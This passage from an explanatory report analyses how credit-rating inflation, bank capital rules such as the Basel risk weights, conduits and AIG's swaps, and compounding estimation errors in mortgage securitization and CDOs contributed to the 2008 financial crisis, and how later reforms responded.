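Ratings still carried information, since deals with more subordination generally contained worse loans. But pools with many low-documentation loans, and pools whose loans were visibly risky, did worse than their ratings implied, even in the early years. This pattern looks less like an effect of boom-time competition than a persistent error in how agencies weighed certain loans, although Ashcraft and colleagues note that theories of ratings shopping also predict more inflated ratings for opaque securities.

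If bargaining power mattered, the banks that brought the most business should have received the best treatment. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared private-label mortgage bonds from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers' deals had less subordination. When the market fell, their bonds also lost more value, and the difference was concentrated in bonds issued from 2004 to 2006. Large issuers may have sold worse loans for reasons the agencies couldn't see, but in that case the agencies were at least wrong to ask for less protection. According to Griffin and colleagues' account of this research, large issuers had to pay higher yields, so investors recognized at least some of the risk.

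Evidence on the effect of competition comes mostly from corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied that market as Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, gained share. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, competition from Fitch inflated Moody's and S&P's ratings and made them less reliable, with no sign of ratings shopping. The effect could well have been greater for mortgage securities, which were more complex and had more concentrated issuers, but the study doesn't measure it.

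Xia (2012) found that S&P's corporate bond ratings improved when S&P faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid. This suggests that competition harms ratings only when issuers choose the agency.

### Internal documents, settlements and the agencies' defence

In emails that the Senate subcommittee published, employees discussed competition openly. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had required much more protection for the senior bonds. In March 2005, another complained that a new version of S&P's mortgage model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share. The SEC had already published a message from an analyst who wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

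Investigators choose the most damaging messages, so emails are weak evidence of how often the conduct they describe occurred. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC's examination covered more than two million emails and turned up only a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged that the effect on its business with issuers had influenced when it tested and introduced updates to its CDO model. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in a similar settlement and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published.

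The agencies' main defence is that they made the same forecasting error as everybody else. S&P's president said that S&P had assumed some decline in housing, based on data going back to the Great Depression, but not the decline that happened. A Moody's executive told the Senate that Moody's had raised both its loss expectations and the protection it required on subprime pools by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006, and had warned publicly about falling lending standards.

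This defence explains a lot, because the models were too optimistic and many AAA ratings would have failed even if every agency had followed its model exactly. That shared error also explains why losses were so large across the whole market. But it does not explain why the deals with the biggest adjustments did worst, why large issuers needed less subordination, or why S&P's downgrades later followed its original disagreements with Moody's. Competition for fees made ratings more generous than the agencies' own forecasts implied, and those forecasts were already wrong. None of these studies measures how much of the loss came from competition and how much from the forecasts.

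The forecasting errors were partly connected to commercial pressure. S&P could have corrected some of its error earlier by updating its models, and it has acknowledged that commercial considerations influenced when it updated them. Griffin and colleagues add that an agency could have seen that its own inputs were uncertain when a rival made very different assumptions.

### What the reforms changed

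Shopping and catering need different remedies. Public disclosure of every rating an issuer requests would largely deal with shopping, because investors could correct for the ratings they don't see. Griffin and colleagues describe the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as calling for such disclosure. Disclosure does little about catering, because the agencies have already changed their ratings and there is no unfavourable one to reveal. Griffin and colleagues would therefore make agencies publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from the model.

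Bolton and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with fees that issuers pay before they learn the rating. An agency would then earn the same from a deal whether or not the issuer liked the rating, though it would still want the issuer to hire it for the next deal.

Mathis and colleagues go further and propose a "platform-pays" model. Ashcraft and colleagues explain that under this model a central platform would choose who rates each deal, instead of the issuer. In May 2010 the Senate passed a similar plan for a board, supervised by the SEC, to assign agencies to structured deals. The final Act only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC reported in December 2012, and Mandel notes that in 2019 and 2020 it was still holding meetings about other ways to pay agencies. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

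Congress also tried to make agencies legally responsible for their ratings. Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had protected them from liability as experts when an issuer included a rating in the prospectus for a public offering. In July 2010 the main agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in the prospectus for public offerings of asset-backed bonds, so the market briefly froze. The SEC then allowed issuers to leave ratings out. The market resumed, but the new liability rarely applied.

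A third change was to remove ratings from federal rules, so that fewer buyers would need a particular letter grade. This addresses Cole and Cooley's complaint but does not change the agencies' own incentives. It also did not bind the states, which regulate insurance companies.

### Ratings since the crisis

New agencies entered the market for structured securities after 2008, when the established agencies had poor reputations. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that the entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which became more generous as the entrants gained market share. This is similar to what Becker and Milbourn found for Fitch, and it happened when investors had good reason to be suspicious of ratings.

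There is some evidence of improvement in CDOs. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated the comparison of single and double ratings on post-crisis deals and found that CDOs with two ratings now had fewer downgrades than those with one, as investors expected. Single ratings had become much more common, and S&P and Moody's disagreed less about AAA tranches. Owlett suggests that issuers had moved their ratings shopping into informal conversations, which disclosure rules would not cover. The improvement is weak evidence that catering had stopped, because it comes from one thesis on a period without a housing crash.

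Concern has since moved to private ratings. US life insurers have bought large amounts of private debt that does not trade publicly, and an agency often rates it in a letter that only the parties to the deal see. State regulators use the rating to decide how much capital the insurer needs. Both the issuer and the insurer want a high rating, so inflated ratings don't depend on a trusting buyer, as they do in Bolton and colleagues' model. Outsiders cannot compare the ratings with later performance, so an agency's public reputation restrains it less.

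Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, published a report comparing private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities. The private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus). The gap could mean that the staff were too strict. The association withdrew the report from its website in 2025. That year the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, warned that smaller agencies rating private debt might have commercial reasons to be generous. Since January 2026, the association's staff have been able to challenge a rating that an insurer uses if their own assessment is at least three notches lower.

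## How bank capital rules created demand for AAA mortgage bonds

A bank funds its assets mostly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. Losses reduce the capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses. But shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so banks tend to treat capital as expensive and look for assets that require little of it.

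The 1988 Basel Accord, an agreement among bank regulators from the major economies, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets (the sum of each asset's value multiplied by its risk weight). An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. A home mortgage that met certain standards had a weight of 50 percent, so $100 of those mortgages required $4.

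### The 2001 rule

In November 2001, US bank regulators tied the risk weight of a securitization tranche to its credit rating. The weights in the table come from the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), except the weight for corporate bonds, which comes from Erel, Nadauld and Stulz's *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (2012).

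| Asset | Risk weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying whole mortgage | 50% | $4.00 |
| AAA or AA tranche | 20% | $1.60 |
| A tranche | 50% | $4.00 |
| BBB tranche | 100% | $8.00 |
| BB tranche | 200% | $16.00 |
| Unrated first-loss piece the bank kept | Dollar for dollar | $100.00 |
| Corporate bond with any rating | 100% | $8.00 |

Before the change, bonds guaranteed by Fannie Mae already had a risk weight of 20 percent, while private-label bonds had a weight of at least 50 percent. The rule gave AAA private-label bonds the same weight as those guaranteed by Fannie Mae. It also let banks hold a AAA tranche with one-fifth of the capital required for a AAA corporate bond, even though the tranche usually paid more interest.

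Suppose a bank has $100 million of mortgages, which require $4 million of capital. It sells them to a securitizer, which divides the pool into an $80 million AAA tranche and $20 million of lower tranches. The bank buys back the AAA tranche, along with $20 million of AAA bonds from a similar deal. It again has $100 million invested in mortgages, but now needs only $1.6 million of capital.

This saving can be reasonable, because other investors now bear the first losses. The rule gave no discount for pooling alone. If the bank had kept the whole deal, it would have needed about $4.3 million in capital, slightly more than for the original mortgages. The deal consisted of $86 million rated AAA or AA, $5 million rated A, $5 million rated BBB, $2 million rated BB and an unrated $2 million at the bottom.

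The saving was dangerous if the rating was wrong, or if banks ended up holding the lower tranches in another form. A bank needed $8 million of capital to hold $100 million of BBB tranches. It needed only $1.6 million, four-fifths less, to hold $100 million of AAA bonds from a CDO backed by such tranches. Hull and White found that the AAA ratings on such CDOs, which allowed this reduction, could not be justified.

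A bank with only the minimum capital behind its AAA tranches would lose all of that capital if the tranches fell in value by 1.6 percent. Banks normally held more than the minimum, but the rule also required them to use the new rating if an agency changed it. A downgrade from AAA to BB multiplied the required capital by ten, probably when the bank was already losing money and would struggle to raise more capital.

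### What the regulators expected

Much of the rule was meant to make banks hold more capital against the riskiest pieces of securitizations, which they often kept and valued using optimistic assumptions. Under the old rules, a bank that sold $100 million of loans and kept a $10 million first-loss piece needed only $8 million of capital, less than it could lose. The new rule required the full $10 million. It raised capital requirements for the bottom of a securitization and lowered them for the top, which broadly matched the order of losses.

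According to the Federal Register, some commenters on the proposal also warned that ratings were not designed for setting capital requirements, and that a bank might be paying the agency for the rating that determined its capital. The regulators answered that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies and made the ratings credible. This argument was weak if investors relied on ratings because the rules rewarded it, or because they assumed that somebody else had checked.

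An earlier draft would have let a bank use the highest rating on a traded tranche. Commenters said this would encourage ratings shopping, so the final rule required the lowest rating. But a traded tranche needed only one rating, and an unfavourable opinion did not count if the issuer had not paid to publish it. The requirement was also useless against catering, because catering left no lower rating to use. The regulators did reserve the power to override a rating they thought inappropriate.

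### Conduits

A bank could reduce its capital requirement further by putting assets in a conduit, a separate legal entity that the bank managed. The conduit bought assets that typically matured in three to five years and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that usually matured within 30 days. It repaid maturing paper by selling new paper. The main buyers were money market funds, which wanted very safe investments and bought the paper largely because the bank guaranteed it.

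*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains how a bank's capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee it gave. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay the conduit's paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash and required no capital.

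In practice the two guarantees were almost the same. Banks typically defined default as a downgrade below BBB or as delinquencies above some threshold. Both tend to happen slowly, while half of the outstanding paper was due within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could stop buying new paper and collect from the bank before the assets were formally in default.

In July 2004, US regulators introduced a capital requirement for short-term liquidity guarantees, equal to 10 percent of the requirement for assets on the balance sheet. A bank that guaranteed $100 of company loans needed 80 cents of capital, compared with $8 if it held the loans itself. For $100 of AAA tranches, the guarantee required 16 cents. The same rule permanently let banks exclude the conduits' assets from their risk-weighted assets, even if accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet.

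US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. This should have limited the use of conduits, since new accounting rules generally required banks to count the conduits' assets. But a bank could avoid counting them by selling an outside investor a note that covered the conduit's expected loss. Suppose an asset has a 0.2 percent chance of losing half its value. Its expected loss is 0.1 percent, so an investor might agree to cover losses up to that amount. If the loss happens, the investor loses 0.1 percent of the asset's value and the bank loses the other 49.9 percent. By one industry estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, these notes equaled just 0.1 percent of conduits' assets. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way and kept them off its balance sheet.

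Commercial paper from conduits barely grew from late 2001, when the accounting rules came under review after Enron's collapse, to January 2004. It then doubled from $650 billion to $1.3 trillion by July 2007. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is what we would expect if conduits existed mainly to save capital, though two countries are a small comparison group.

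Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. The study found no such relation for conduits with credit guarantees, which gave investors the same protection but saved the bank no capital. The official capital ratio, based on risk-weighted assets, had no statistically significant relation to the use of either kind. Acharya and colleagues suggest this is an instance of Goodhart's law. Banks short of capital could use conduits to keep their official ratios steady, so the ratio no longer showed which ones were short.

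When investors stopped buying new paper in August 2007, the banks had to pay. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008, and only 2.5 percent of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion, assuming that conduits lost 5 to 15 percent of their assets' value. The totals are rough because nobody published the actual loss rates, but the split between banks and investors is much more certain because it follows from who got repaid.

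Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion of paper at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's $90.9 billion of Tier 1 capital (the strongest kind, mostly common shares and retained profits). The conduits of ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had issued $68.6 billion, more than twice the bank's $31.2 billion of Tier 1 capital. Conduits also held company loans, credit card debts and other assets, so not all of this was exposure to American mortgages.

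The few banks that reported their income from conduits earned only about 0.1 percent of the assets a year for taking this risk. Acharya and colleagues estimate that funding 8 percent of the assets with capital would have cost 0.4 percent a year more than funding them entirely with debt, so conduits would have lost money if banks had needed full capital. That estimate assumes a risk weight of 100 percent. At the 20 percent weight of a AAA tranche in the United States, the additional cost would have been only 0.08 percent, slightly less than what banks earned. The capital saving therefore better explains why banks put loans in conduits than why American banks put AAA bonds in them.

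### AIG's swaps for European banks

A bank could also keep its assets and reduce its capital requirement by paying someone else to insure them. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover losses if a loan or bond defaults. Under the Basel Accord, a bank that bought this protection from another bank could generally use the 20 percent risk weight for a claim on a bank, instead of the 100 percent weight for a company loan. The insurer AIG could sell this protection through a French bank it owned, Banque AIG.

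In its annual report for 2007, AIG put the face value of its swaps on very senior slices of debt at $527 billion. It stated that banks, mainly in Europe, had bought $379 billion of these to reduce their capital requirements rather than their risk. The slices were so senior that neither side expected AIG to pay out.

If all of those assets had been company loans, the swaps would have reduced the banks' required capital from $8 to $1.60 per $100, or by about $24 billion in total. The actual reduction was smaller because some of the assets were mortgages that already had a lower weight. The swaps made the banks' official capital ratios depend on AIG's survival, a risk that the 20 percent weight barely reflected.

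AIG nearly failed because of other swaps, which covered about $78 billion of CDOs, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. As the CDOs lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the buyers of that protection demanded more collateral than AIG could provide. If AIG had failed, the European banks would have lost their capital relief in the middle of the crisis.

### Why some banks bought so much more than others

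If low capital requirements were enough to make banks buy AAA mortgage bonds, most banks should have bought them. Erel and colleagues estimated how many highly rated tranches 231 publicly traded US bank holding companies owned at the end of 2006. They counted tranches rated A or higher and backed by mortgages or other loans, excluding those guaranteed by the government, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

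The median bank held about 0.15 percent of its assets in these securities, while 14 banks with large trading businesses averaged nearly 5 percent. Including conduits and similar vehicles, Citigroup held 10.7 percent, or roughly $201 billion, compared with 5.1 percent at Bank of America and 4.3 percent at JPMorgan Chase. Citigroup's common equity was 6.3 percent of its assets, so a 60 percent loss on these holdings would have wiped out that equity.

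All these banks faced the same risk weights, so the weights alone cannot explain why their holdings differed. Banks that did more securitization themselves tended to hold more of the bonds. Erel and colleagues suggest that these banks had unsold bonds in stock, employed people who felt they understood them, and may have kept some to reassure investors. They could also be left with bonds that nobody wanted when the market turned in 2007.

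They found little support for some popular alternative explanations. Banks with larger holdings did not give their top executives worse pay incentives or have less independent risk management. Large banks held more than small ones, but among large banks, holdings did not increase with size, which they might have done if the biggest banks had been counting on a government rescue. However, the pay data covers only top executives, and the people who bought the bonds were often traders.

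Capital rules could still have mattered more to banks that securitized loans. Erel and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with this if those banks gained the most from saving capital. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), they had favoured the idea that banks held tranches to convince investors of their quality.

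The timing is also inconclusive. By the narrowest measure, the banks' total holdings rose from $64 billion in 2002 to $228 billion in 2006. But average holdings rose only from 1.29 percent of assets in 2002 to 1.50 percent in 2005. Banks first had to report these holdings by rating in 2002, after the new risk weights had taken effect, so a similar comparison with the years before the rule is impossible.

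Most likely, the capital rules let a few banks build up enormous positions with little capital, and the banks' securitization businesses gave them both the bonds and a reason to keep them. The rules matter less in this explanation than in accounts where every bank sought low risk weights. They were still important, because a bank that had needed $8 of capital for every $100 of AAA bonds would have found it much harder to hold so many.

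Erel and colleagues found no relation between a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches and the usual measures of its risk before the crisis, after allowing for size and other characteristics. But from July 2007 to the end of 2008, shares in the fifth of banks with the largest holdings returned about 14 percentage points less than shares in the fifth with the smallest.

### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on US mortgage positions in 2007. Its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*, published in April 2008, attributes about two-thirds of this to the desk that created and traded CDOs. Much of the desk's loss came from "super senior" slices, which ranked above a CDO's ordinary AAA tranches. UBS had kept these slices from its own deals and bought others.

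Large banks used fixed risk weights to calculate the capital for loans, but for trading positions they used value-at-risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. They usually based this estimate on past price movements, and AAA bonds had hardly moved in price, so the bonds appeared to have little risk.

UBS bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on many of its super senior positions. Its analysts had concluded from past prices that this was enough. UBS then treated the positions as fully hedged, so they did not count toward the desk's value-at-risk limit. A $1 billion position with protection on the first $40 million of losses added nothing to the total, although UBS could still lose the other $960 million.

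The desk could also borrow within UBS at a low rate, however hard the bonds would be to sell. A bond that paid slightly more than this rate looked profitable, and the bonus system did not properly separate traders' skill from the benefit of cheap funding. The desk therefore had little reason to ask whether a mortgage CDO deserved its rating. UBS was reporting on its own failures, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated them, though the report covers the responsibility of individual senior managers in less detail.

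### Letting banks use their own models

UBS's losses show that a bank can misjudge its risks even when a ratings-based rule plays little part. But Basel II, the next version of the Basel Accord, relied more heavily on banks' own estimates. Approved banks could estimate the probability that each borrower would default, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement.

The formula is essentially the one for pool losses given earlier, with M set to a level so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. For a mortgage with a loss given default of 20 percent and the correlation of 0.15 that Basel II used for home loans, a default probability of 2 percent gives a requirement of about $3.10 per $100. If the bank reports 1 percent instead, the requirement falls by more than a third, to about $2. It may take years for defaults to show that the estimate was too low.

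US regulators had warned of this danger in 2001, writing in the Federal Register that banks using internal ratings would have an incentive to rate their assets "in a way that minimizes the effective capital requirement". At the time, they allowed internal ratings only for a narrow class of guarantees to commercial paper programmes.

German banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages from 2007, so a bank could have some loans under the new approach and others under the old fixed weights at the same time. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used this overlap to compare the two approaches. It found that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than loans under the old approach, but defaulted more often.

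Even a model built without any intent to understate risk could have been too optimistic in those years, since it would have relied on data from before the crisis. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew about at least some of the risk. The risk estimates banks gave the regulator no longer matched the ones they used to set prices. Replacing agencies' ratings with banks' models had removed the issuer's influence over the estimate but given the bank more influence over it.

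### Basel III and the American rules

Basel III, which regulators began to agree on in 2010, requires more capital and relies less on any single measure of risk. Its leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, including many that are off the balance sheet. A bank that held only AAA tranches would have needed at least $3 of capital per $100 of tranches instead of $1.60. But a leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so if it is the tightest limit on a bank, the bank has a reason to choose the riskier asset.

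A further agreement in 2017 added an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. If the standard risk weights give a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its models give $50 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

In 2013, US bank regulators replaced credit ratings with a formula in the capital rules for securitizations, to comply with the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on ratings in federal rules. The formula uses the capital requirement for the underlying loans, the share of those loans in serious trouble, and the tranche's place in the order of losses. For a new pool of mortgages with a 50 percent risk weight, a bank must hold about $79 of capital per $100 of a tranche that covers losses between 4 and 5 percent of the pool.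 Under the 2001 rule, it would have needed $8 if an agency had rated the tranche BBB. A senior tranche with 20 percent subordination still requires only $1.60.

This is a big improvement for thin tranches, which did the most damage in CDOs. The formula also no longer depends on what an issuer pays a rating agency. But it treats two new pools alike if their loans have the same risk weight and nobody has missed a payment, even if one lender checked its borrowers and the other did not. A decline in lending standards therefore does not affect the result until the loans go bad.

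Regulators also closed most of the gap that conduits had used. In 2010, new accounting rules brought many conduits back onto banks' balance sheets, and US regulators ended the exclusion that they had made permanent in 2004.

The United States has been slower to adopt the 2017 agreement. In July 2023, regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk. Banks campaigned against the plan because it would have raised their requirements considerably, and regulators abandoned that version. In late 2025 they were preparing a replacement, and that November they loosened the leverage requirements for the largest banks. But large US banks already face a stricter floor than Basel's in some respects, because Dodd-Frank prevents their models from reducing required capital below the level set by the standard American risk weights.

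## How errors at each stage combined

A bank with $1.60 of capital behind every $100 of AAA tranches was safe only if the lender, the appraiser and the rating agency had all done their work reasonably well, and it would have struggled to tell if they hadn't. Coval and colleagues tested errors in one input at a time, but several inputs could be wrong at once.

### One error at each stage

The mortgage pool in the earlier rating example had a default probability of 10 percent, a loss given default of 40 percent and a correlation of 10 percent. Suppose all three estimates were too low. Lenders had become careless about screening, so the true default probability was 14 percent. Appraisers had overvalued the houses, so each default cost the trust 50 percent of the loan. The rating agency had underestimated how much borrowers depended on the same conditions, so the true correlation was 20 percent.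 The same formula then gives the following chances of loss.

| What was wrong | Chance of loss with 20% subordination | Increase | Chance of loss with 10% subordination | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 40,000 | | 2.1% | |
| Default probability | 1 in 3,150 | 13 times | 8.2% | 4 times |
| Loss given default | 1 in 2,000 | 20 times | 6.3% | 3 times |
| Correlation | 1 in 480 | 82 times | 6.5% | 3 times |
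| All three | 1 in 36 | 1,100 times | 23% | 11 times |

The expected loss on the whole pool, which is the default probability times the loss given default, rises only from 4 to 7 percent. But the tranche with 20 percent subordination goes from far safer than AAA requires to riskier than the average BBB bond.

These errors are illustrative, not measurements from a real pool. The 4-point error in the default probability is realistic, though, since it matches the smallest yearly error that Rajan and colleagues found. Correlation appears to have the largest effect partly because the example doubles it. If the true value of each input had been 25 percent above its estimate, the error in loss given default alone would have multiplied the senior tranche's risk by about 20, and the error in either default probability or correlation alone would have multiplied it by between five and six.

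Together, the three errors raise the senior tranche's risk by much less than the product of their separate increases, a factor of about 20,000 that would imply roughly a one in two chance of loss. If the estimates are right, the tranche loses money only when the shared market conditions, M, fall at least 4.05 standard deviations below average. The default error alone reduces this threshold to 3.42 standard deviations, and all three errors together reduce it to 1.91. Because of the shape of the bell curve, each step of the same size toward the average multiplies the probability of loss by a smaller factor than the last. Moving the threshold from four standard deviations to three makes a loss 43 times as likely, but moving it from two to one makes a loss only seven times as likely.

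The errors also overlap. When correlation is higher, a smaller fall in M is enough to cause heavy losses, so a given increase in the default probability moves the threshold by less. The correlation error multiplies the risk by 82 if it is the only error, but by only 7 if the other two are present. The percentage of the final risk attributed to the lender, the appraiser or the agency therefore depends on the order in which their errors are counted, so it makes little sense to assign one to each.

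Suppose a CDO buys the tranche covering losses from 10 to 11 percent in each of 100 such pools. With accurate estimates and independent pools, 8 percent subordination is enough to make its top slice AAA. With all three errors, about 23 of the 100 tranches fail on average, and that top slice is almost certain to lose money even if the pools are independent. If the same conditions drive every pool, a top slice with 30 percent subordination loses money about 22 percent of the time, up from 1.8 percent.

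The size of the losses differs even more. When the AAA tranche of the mortgage pool takes a loss, it loses about 5 percent of its face value on average, compared with about 94 percent when the top slice of the CDO with 30 percent subordination takes one, because the tranches backing that slice are so thin.

In the real market, the three errors that the example treats as separate were connected. A rating agency could base its rating on a lender's mistake, a single event could make estimates at several stages wrong, and demand from CDOs could change what lenders did.

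### Ratings taken as given

In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used documents and 87 interviews to study how people valued these securities. He found that different specialists handled mortgage securities and CDOs, even though the two were built in much the same way. Mortgage specialists had traditionally worried most about prepayment, the risk that borrowers would repay early when interest rates were low. CDO specialists, who had started with corporate debt, worried about default and built their models around correlation. The two groups usually worked in separate departments of the banks and rating agencies.

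Rating a CDO made of mortgage bonds required knowledge of both mortgages and CDO structures. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all accepted the ratings their mortgage groups had already given the bonds, and asked their CDO groups to analyse only the CDO's structure. The CDO analysts mostly treated the deal as another version of a product they already knew.

Here, one party's proxy became the next party's input. If careless screening had raised a pool's default probability from 10 to 14 percent, the CDO analyst would see a BBB rating rather than a wrong default probability that might look suspicious. The rating also left out whether different pools would fail together. According to MacKenzie, mortgage specialists had no explicit concept of correlation, so the correlation error in the example should stand for any method that understates how often many borrowers default together.

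An agency could reasonably divide the work, since checking every loan again would have been expensive, but each group needed to know what the other's ratings assumed. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) shows how badly the two sets of ratings fitted together. The AAA tranches of subprime mortgage deals had 23 percent subordination on average. The junior AAA tranches of CDOs made mainly from BBB bonds had only 25 percent, although their collateral was far more fragile. The BBB bonds would be worthless once losses in the mortgage pools reached about 8 percent.

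In early 2007, forecasters generally expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent. Mortgage bonds rated AAA would have lost money only if losses exceeded five to eight times the forecast, but losses of about 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast would have wiped out a CDO made from BBB bonds, assuming those bonds failed together.

The agencies also rated each deal separately, so they had little opportunity to notice how often the same bonds appeared. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 subprime BBB bonds appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, or nearly seven times each on average. An investor who bought several CDOs to spread the risk could have been buying exposure to the same few pools. Many CDOs could replace their collateral for up to five years, so a CDO from 2004 could end up exposed to the much worse loans of 2006.

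### When one cause produces several errors

If three independent mistakes each had a 20 percent chance of occurring, all three would occur together less than 1 percent of the time. But if one event caused all three, they would occur together 20 percent of the time.

A fall in house prices raises defaults, reduces what lenders recover from foreclosed houses and affects many borrowers at once. An analyst who is too optimistic about house prices will therefore probably underestimate the default probability, the loss given default and the correlation between defaults, and so will analysts at every other firm that shares the forecast.

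A small error in the house price forecast could put BBB tranches at risk of a downgrade, even if prices kept rising. Cordell and colleagues cite an April 2005 analysis in which Lehman Brothers warned that newly issued BBB tranches risked a downgrade if house price growth slowed to 5 percent by the end of that year. Lehman judged that the protection beneath these tranches suited a market in which prices rose by 5 to 8 percent for the life of the bonds.

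CDOs also became much more dependent on house prices, partly because other assets had performed poorly. In 1999 and 2000, only 21 percent of the collateral in the CDOs that Cordell and colleagues studied was related to mortgages. The rest included bonds backed by aircraft leases, loans to franchise businesses and mobile homes. Many of these did badly in the recession of 2000–01, and a Moody's analyst later said the industry had concluded that diversifying for its own sake was unwise. Managers moved into home mortgages, which had performed well. By 2006, subprime bonds and other CDOs dominated the collateral.

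The agencies then gave CDOs credit for holding bonds from several issuers. But they also rewarded issuers for spreading each pool's loans across the country, so different issuers' pools usually had a similar geographic mix. The pools had also usually been assembled at about the same time.

Shared causes make the damage easier to explain but weaken the claim that the links between parties caused it. If everybody had separately made the same mistake about house prices, many of the same bonds would have failed without anyone relying on anyone else's numbers. But the forward links are still needed to explain why the CDO groups didn't find the mistake when they had a second chance to look at the bonds.

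### How CDOs may have encouraged lending

CDOs could also have affected the loans themselves. Investors who bought the lower tranches of each mortgage deal had the most reason to examine the loans because they would lose money first. If they disliked a pool, the securitizer might have to pay them more or leave out the worst loans. MacKenzie argues that CDOs displaced these investors. A CDO could pay more for a BBB bond than they could because it could repackage most of the bond into AAA-rated securities.

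For example, suppose a CDO buys $100 million of BBB bonds that pay 1.8 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, or an extra $1.8 million a year. It sells $75 million of AAA bonds that pay 0.44 points above the benchmark, the average that Cordell and colleagues found for floating-rate AAA tranches, which costs it $330,000 a year. It also sells $20 million of lower-rated bonds that pay 1.5 points above the benchmark, which costs $300,000 a year. Nearly $1.2 million a year is left for the manager's fees and the owners of the bottom $5 million. If the AAA bonds had been rated BBB, as Hull thought they should be in the limiting case, their buyers would have wanted about 1.8 points too, leaving only about $150,000.

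An overly generous CDO rating could thus support demand for the loans at the start of the chain. Bratton and Levitin go further, arguing that the boom in subprime securities could never have happened without financing from CDOs and similar vehicles.

CDOs bought most of the lower tranches. Of the $77 billion of subprime BBB bonds issued between 1998 and 2007, bonds worth $64 billion ended up at least partly in CDOs or served as the reference for CDO contracts. From 2002 to mid-2006, the share was consistently around 90 percent. CDOs had trouble selling their own lower tranches, so they sold them to each other. Between 58 and 74 percent of CDO tranches originally rated from BBB to AA, by value, went into other CDOs or served as a reference for them.

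This does not prove that CDOs caused lending standards to fall. CDOs already bought 83 percent of the BBB bonds issued in 2001 and 88 percent of those issued in 2002, before the big jump in subprime lending. The volume they bought grew along with the lending, but they may have either encouraged lenders or bought what lenders would have produced anyway. Cordell and colleagues say the causal link still has to be established.

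The price CDOs paid probably mattered less than their lack of scrutiny. BBB bonds made up only about 3 percent of subprime bonds by value. If other investors had demanded an extra 3 percentage points of interest to hold them, the average cost of funding a subprime loan would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points, which most borrowers would hardly have noticed. A buyer of BBB bonds who refused to accept badly checked loans could have had a much bigger effect, because the issuer would have had to change the pool, keep the tranche or abandon the deal.

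After 2005, some of the demand from CDOs had no direct connection to new lending, because synthetic CDOs used credit default swaps to take on the risk of mortgage bonds without buying them. The industry agreed on a standard contract for such swaps in mid-2005, and 93 percent of the synthetic collateral in these CDOs came after that. Swaps allowed bonds worth $64 billion to provide $140 billion of CDO collateral. They did not fund anyone's mortgage, but they increased the eventual losses for the investors who had taken on the risk.

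### Where the losses fell

In the worked example, the AAA tranche of a mortgage pool became much riskier than its rating implied but usually had only small losses, while the top slice of a CDO usually lost nearly everything if it lost anything. Actual losses followed the same pattern.

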